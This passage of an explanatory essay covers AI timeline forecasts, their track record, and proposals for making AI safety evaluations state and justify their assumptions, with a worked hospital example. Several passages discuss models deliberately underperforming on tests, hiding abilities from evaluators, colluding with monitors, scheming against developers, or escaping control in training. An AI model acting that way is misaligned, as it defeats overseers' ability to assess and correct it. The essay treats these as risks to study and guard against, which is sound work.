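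Exaggeration could also distort the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so $u-1$ grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. If the first figure was accurate but the second should have been 1.6, $u-1$ doubled only about every five and a half months. The project's shorter estimate therefore assumes that people exaggerate about as much as they used to.

The full model can also estimate the date from time horizons or from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date. This agreement is weaker support because he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views.

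The forecasts in earlier versions also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

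These swings show how uncertain the forecast is, but naming its parts is still useful because a critic can find better evidence for one of the numbers and recalculate the date.

### One report moves the forecast

In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the near-doubling in the company's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

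The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran the full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

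That last method relies on the tail of a model whose prediction has just failed, keeping only the futures whose settings happened to produce rapid acceleration. If something the model leaves out caused the acceleration, those settings may be wrong, and so may the date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

The new evidence is also thin for such a large change. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3x and 3x, and outsiders still can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who said the report "is missing too much." Zvi thinks in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying, but he still puts the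 chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### How forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares results with forecasts that he and others made, many of them for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
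| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

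Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

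The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to 75% in July, and the August update gave 70% to 90%. The grade depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February, or 84% with the median.

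It also depends on what one measures. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centers, while uplift, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues considered AI's contribution to the pace of progress to be five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, closely related measures had made the same scenario look first far too fast and then too slow.

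### Many questions, one surprise

A long list of wrong forecasts can amount to one mistake. If $n$ results all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.6. Suppose each result has an even chance of coming in above the forecast. Ten independent results would all do so about once in a thousand times, but if one shared cause decides them all, it would happen half the time.

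There was probably a shared cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often assumed something between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several curves to past data and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Anyone who underestimated reasoning models would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons together.

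Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo, for example, partly defers to two colleagues in his estimate of the doubling time. So when several well-known forecasters shorten their timelines in the same week after reading the same report, their revisions provide much less evidence than several independent studies would.

A forecaster's record also has limited external validity. The forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks were right about employment, so skill on one type of question doesn't guarantee skill on another. None of the scored questions was about whether a much more capable model will stay under human control, so people who predicted rapid progress have earned some trust about the speed of progress but very little about control.

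### What would change their minds?

Yudkowsky points out that a theory isn't false just because it is hard to refute. One toss can refute the theory that a coin always lands heads but not the theory that it is fair, and that is no reason to prefer the first theory. He is right, but a theory that predicts an event with only some probability should still lose support when the event doesn't happen. Suppose you are 90% sure that an investment fund is a fraud, and that a fraud has a 50% chance of collapsing in any two-year period. After two years without a collapse, you should be 82% sure, and after ten years only 22%.

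People who expect capable AI to turn on us could make their view testable in the same way, by stating how likely this is at each level of capability and what signs should come first. Without such numbers, they can say that each safe new model wasn't capable enough to turn on us. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a similar approach to Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI." It defines the term precisely and describes what progress before 2027 would have to look like.

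The AI Futures Project's forecast is already testable. If uplift was 2 in August 2026 and $u-1$ doubles every five months, uplift should be 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June. A good experiment that found 1.5 in June would be strong evidence against the forecast, whereas another staff survey would be weak evidence either way. A year of slower progress than forecast might still not make the forecasters confident of slow progress. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty may grow if timelines come to look longer, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. The forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as they can, so a pause would leave the forecasts untested.

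Skeptics should also say what observations would change their minds, because waiting for a catastrophe means finding out too late. Naam's case would weaken if AI performance on real work caught up with performance on benchmarks. If OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of about 16 minutes doubled every 131 days, as METR's horizons have since 2023, it would pass an hour around July 2027. A skeptic about danger could agree to reconsider if a new model showed a serious harmful tendency that earlier models lacked and that nobody had predicted from tests of those models.

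An audit would show which of the two theories about the fund is true by checking whether the manager has the money. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to train some models to have hidden aims, mix them with ordinary models, and ask auditors who don't know which is which to identify them. If auditors kept succeeding as models became more capable, and found nothing in the ordinary models, people who fear hidden aims would have a reason to worry less. If auditors began to miss the planted aims, a clean record would no longer be a reason to feel safe. But planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident, so someone would still have to defend the assumption that results for one apply to the other.

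## Requiring developers to state and defend their assumptions

When an AI developer publishes a test result, it usually chooses which of the underlying assumptions to mention. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify each key assumption behind any tests they cite as evidence that a model is safe. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate.

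Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are concerned with catastrophic harm from AI. They distinguish misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, from autonomy, in which a model causes harm by acting on its own.

### Ten assumptions

To test an existing model, evaluators list the ways it could cause serious harm and design *proxy tasks*, which are safer stand-ins for harmful tasks. If they can't get the model to do the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. For future models, evaluators look for *precursor capabilities*, which should appear before dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a complicated back door.

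Barnett and Thiergart find three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. The table gives their verdict on whether a developer could justify each:

| Models | Assumption | For misuse | For autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps | Much harder |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task can't do the harmful one | Perhaps | Unclear how |
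| Existing | Evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities | Perhaps | Unclear how |
| Future | Evaluators have considered every threat from the next models | Perhaps later, but not yet | Not feasible |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursors | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous abilities can't appear without the precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
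| Future | Evaluators have brought out the precursors fully | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | Precursors appear early enough for developers to stop | No | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible | May be feasible |
| Future | Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record yet | No track record yet |

Failing a proxy task supports a claim of safety only if every model capable of the real harm would succeed at the task. For example, a model's failure to break into a practice server by a known method does not show that it is safe if it could break into real servers by some other method.

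A model may also fail a test because the evaluators didn't try hard enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. When other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

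The problem is more manageable for misuse, because evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting harmful work out of the model. A developer can help evaluators by giving them a version without safety training, which attackers can't get unless someone steals or publishes the model's weights. For autonomy, evaluators would have to find nearly everything the model can do, and the model might deliberately underperform.

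These verdicts date from 2024, and some could change. Forecasters now have a track record, for instance, but they mostly underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, so a regulator would have little reason to accept a developer's assurance that dangerous abilities are still two years away.

### What if a developer can't justify an assumption?

Under the proposal, developers should stop work on a high-risk system unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Given the verdicts in the table, this would stop development of any high-risk model whose developer relies on such tests to rule out autonomous harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests anyway, because the results are useful, but shouldn't cite them as proof of safety.

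A developer could fairly complain that a rule it cannot satisfy is a ban. It could instead argue that the model is safe because another system monitors it, but that argument depends on assumptions too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) mentions two: that the model's written reasoning is faithful to how it actually reasons, and that the model and its monitor don't collude.

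The proposal would also take up the time of scarce experts, who would have to write and review the justifications, though a regulator could limit the full procedure to claims about severe harm. A halt could be a much bigger drawback, because it would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart don't estimate how much would be lost, and whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is what people disagree about.

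Developers would also have an incentive to leave assumptions out, because a shorter list gives critics less to attack and makes the developer look more secure. Outside reviewers could counter this by writing their own list before reading the developer's, and treating any assumption the developer left out as unjustified. They would need enough access to the model to do this well. Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold details that might alert attackers to new threats. That exception is sensible, but reviewers should still see those details.

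"Very high probability" also needs a number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives one from the costs of being wrong. Let $L$ be how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly, and let $O$ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is then reasonable if the test result multiplies those odds by no more than

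$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O}$$

Suppose "unsafe" means one harmful reply in 1,000 and "safe" means half that rate. A regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times worse than a delay and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. The evidence must reduce those odds a hundredfold, which takes about 9,200 test prompts with no harmful replies. A second regulator weighs the two outcomes the same way but starts from odds of 1 to 99 that the system is unsafe. For this regulator, $\tau$ is 0.99, and about 20 such prompts are enough. The formula makes the standard explicit, but regulators who disagree about the starting odds will still disagree about how much testing is enough.

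### Three conditions for relying on a clean result

Kaur names three things that an evaluator must establish before applying a test result to deployment:

- *Statistical sufficiency*: the sample is large enough to distinguish a safe model from a lucky one.
- *Distributional validity*: the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment.
- *Structural generalization*: the model avoids the harm itself and hasn't just learned to refuse familiar wordings.

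Evaluators can calculate whether they meet the condition on sample size. A model that gives harmful replies to 1 prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without giving any. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59%. A benchmark run with no harmful replies is therefore good evidence against the higher rate under test conditions, but weak evidence against the lower one. The evidence is weaker still if the prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variations, and replies to the same template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

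The other two conditions require evidence from outside the benchmark. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle this.

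The two lists of assumptions complement each other. Barnett and Thiergart don't mention sample size, so all three of their assumptions about an existing model could hold for a test that is too small to be useful. Kaur takes the category of harm as given and doesn't ask whether evaluators have overlooked a threat.

Kaur also proposes measuring whether evaluators tried hard enough by running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose the procedure finds the ability in 90% of attempts on such a model and raises a false alarm in 10% of attempts on models without it. One attempt that finds nothing then reduces the odds that a model has the ability ninefold. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable models for comparison but almost never publish this detection rate. The rate would be too high for a new model that recognizes tests and hides what it can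 do.

### What Europe's code and safety cases require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires tests to have external validity. According to the glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this means results can be "used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment." A developer may show this by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. Such documentation is useful, but a developer could record every difference without showing that they are harmless.

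Other provisions come closer to what Barnett and Thiergart want. Before release, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and gives the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which" its justification "would no longer hold." Developers must also state the assumptions behind their estimates of when a future model will reach the next level of risk. Their evaluators must be at least as good as the relevant attackers at bringing out a model's abilities.

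Signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. This resembles the proposed halt, but the developer decides this itself. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

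Legal rules may also miss risks that arise before release. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a dangerous model could escape control during training or internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act and a California law, applies its risk assessment to publicly released models, but to internal use only in some cases.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. Because a safety case names the use, the developer also has to argue for external validity. Developers often leave their assumptions vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 50% on stating its essential assumptions, because its framework acknowledged that safety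 cases need many assumptions but didn't spell them out.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument, based on test results, that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth needed to scheme against its developer. The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases," each arguing the opposite of one of its essential claims. In one, they objected that DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, that the tests of awareness were narrow, and that the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Counter-cases address developers' incentive to leave out assumptions, because the reviewers gain nothing by overlooking one.

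### Declaring where a system may operate

Makers of automated cars declare each car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, areas, weather and traffic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that this domain is part of any safety claim, because the evidence covers only the conditions in which the car drove.

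Comparisons between companies can mislead if their domains differ. California has published how often test cars' automated systems disengaged, but a company with fewer disengagements may have chosen easier routes. A study of Waymo's cars avoided part of this problem by comparing their record over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Its conclusion still applies only to similar places and conditions. Lin and colleagues also note that demonstrating differences in rare, severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than the study covered.

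In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was operating outside the system's declared conditions when it hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognize a truck crossing the car's path. Tesla stated in its guidance that Autopilot was for limited-access highways, but the software let drivers use it on roads with cross traffic. The Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

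A safeguard like this replaces an assumption about users with one about software. The manufacturer can have the car check its location against a map instead of trusting drivers to stay on suitable roads. A hospital can block photographs if its test included none, which fixes the coverage failure in the earlier example. But software can enforce only the conditions it can detect, and it often can't detect that a nurse has left out a symptom.

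### One claim written out in full

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that, over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 100 of an AI assistant's answers to staff questions about medication will contain a harmful error. The declared domain is written questions in English about adult patients. All figures in this example are invented.

| Assumption | Evidence | Check | Finding that would withdraw the claim |
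|---|---|---|---|
| The low error rate isn't luck | Four harmful errors in 2,000 random questions from last year, so the rate is below 0.46% with 95% confidence | Recount with one question from each group of near-duplicates | The upper limit rises above 0.6% |
| The graders notice harmful errors | Two pharmacists graded every answer | Hide 50 known errors among the answers | They miss more than ten |
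| Questions stay within the domain | Software blocks photographs, other languages and children's cases | Review 1,500 answered questions in the first month | Any question is outside the domain |
| The assistant does as well on new questions as on last year's | Prescribing rules and staff training haven't changed | Grade 500 live answers in the first month | Three or more contain harmful errors |
| The hospital is using the system it tested | A contract fixes the model's weights, instructions and tools | Check the version records every day | The provider changes any of them |
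| The assistant behaves the same in tests as in use | The test replayed real questions in their usual format | Search its reasoning in both settings for signs that it suspects a test | Such signs are much more common in the test |

The limits in the first three rows have to share one safety margin. If the recount puts the error rate at up to 0.6% and the pharmacists catch only 80% of errors, the true rate could be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75%. If none of the 1,500 questions checked is outside the domain, up to about 0.2% of all questions still could be. Even if the assistant got all of those wrong, the total error rate would be about 0.95%. But if a hospital let each assumption use up the whole margin, it could pass every check and still have an error rate above 1%.

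Grading live answers is the most useful check because it would expose the failure of almost any assumption in the table, and even of assumptions nobody listed. If the true error rate is 0.2%, as in the test, the hospital has about an 8% chance of withdrawing the claim needlessly. If the rate has risen to 1%, the hospital has about an 88% chance of detecting the increase, assuming the pharmacists miss no errors. The hospital could do this grading in a silent trial, before staff see any answers.

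The claim covers only the assistant's answers, so the table doesn't need to assume that staff will follow good advice or ignore bad advice. A claim that patients will suffer fewer medication errors would need both assumptions, with evidence for each.

Withdrawing the claim doesn't always require switching the assistant off. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" that specifies in advance what happens when a justification fails. The institution might permit a narrower use, collect more evidence, or reconsider decisions it has already made. For example, if new rules changed the correct doses of blood thinners, the hospital could block questions about those drugs and review the assistant's recent answers on them.

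### What ten assumptions cost

A long list of assumptions makes a claim look weak, even if each assumption is well supported. If ten independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If they aren't independent, that chance can be as high as 95%, when they always fail together, or as low as 50%, when no two ever fail at once and the 5% risks add up. For ten independent assumptions to have a 95% chance of all being true, each would have to be about 99.5% likely.

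The 60% is the chance that every assumption is true. The claim itself may be more likely, because it could still be true when some assumption fails. If it would be true in half of those cases, its probability is 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%. A safety margin also helps, because "the error rate rises by less than 0.2 points" is much more likely to be true than "the error rate doesn't change."

Replacing the list with the uniformity premise, or with a local version such as "the hospital resembles the test in every way that affects the result," makes the multiplication harder to see but doesn't avoid it. If the premise implies all ten assumptions, it can't be more likely than all ten together. If the assumptions are independent and each is 95% likely, the premise is at most 60% likely. Anyone who considers the premise 95% likely has to believe that the individual assumptions are each more than 95% likely,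 or that they nearly always fail together.

A developer's track record is a better argument for judging the whole claim at once. Suppose a developer has made 40 claims of this kind, using the same procedure, and 38 turned out to be true. That record supports a probability of around 95% for the next claim without anyone multiplying probabilities. It already reflects how often assumptions fail together and how often an unlisted difference matters. Under the European code, a developer setting its safety margin may consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments."

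Using the record still assumes that the next claim resembles the previous 40, which may not hold for a new kind of model or user. The hospital also needs the list of assumptions to know what to monitor. If the list implies 60% while the record implies 95%, the hospital should find out why. The developer may have been too pessimistic about individual assumptions, or its earlier claims may have been easier. Few developers could make this comparison today, because they would first have to publish many claims and check them after release, as OpenAI has begun to do with its simulated deployments.
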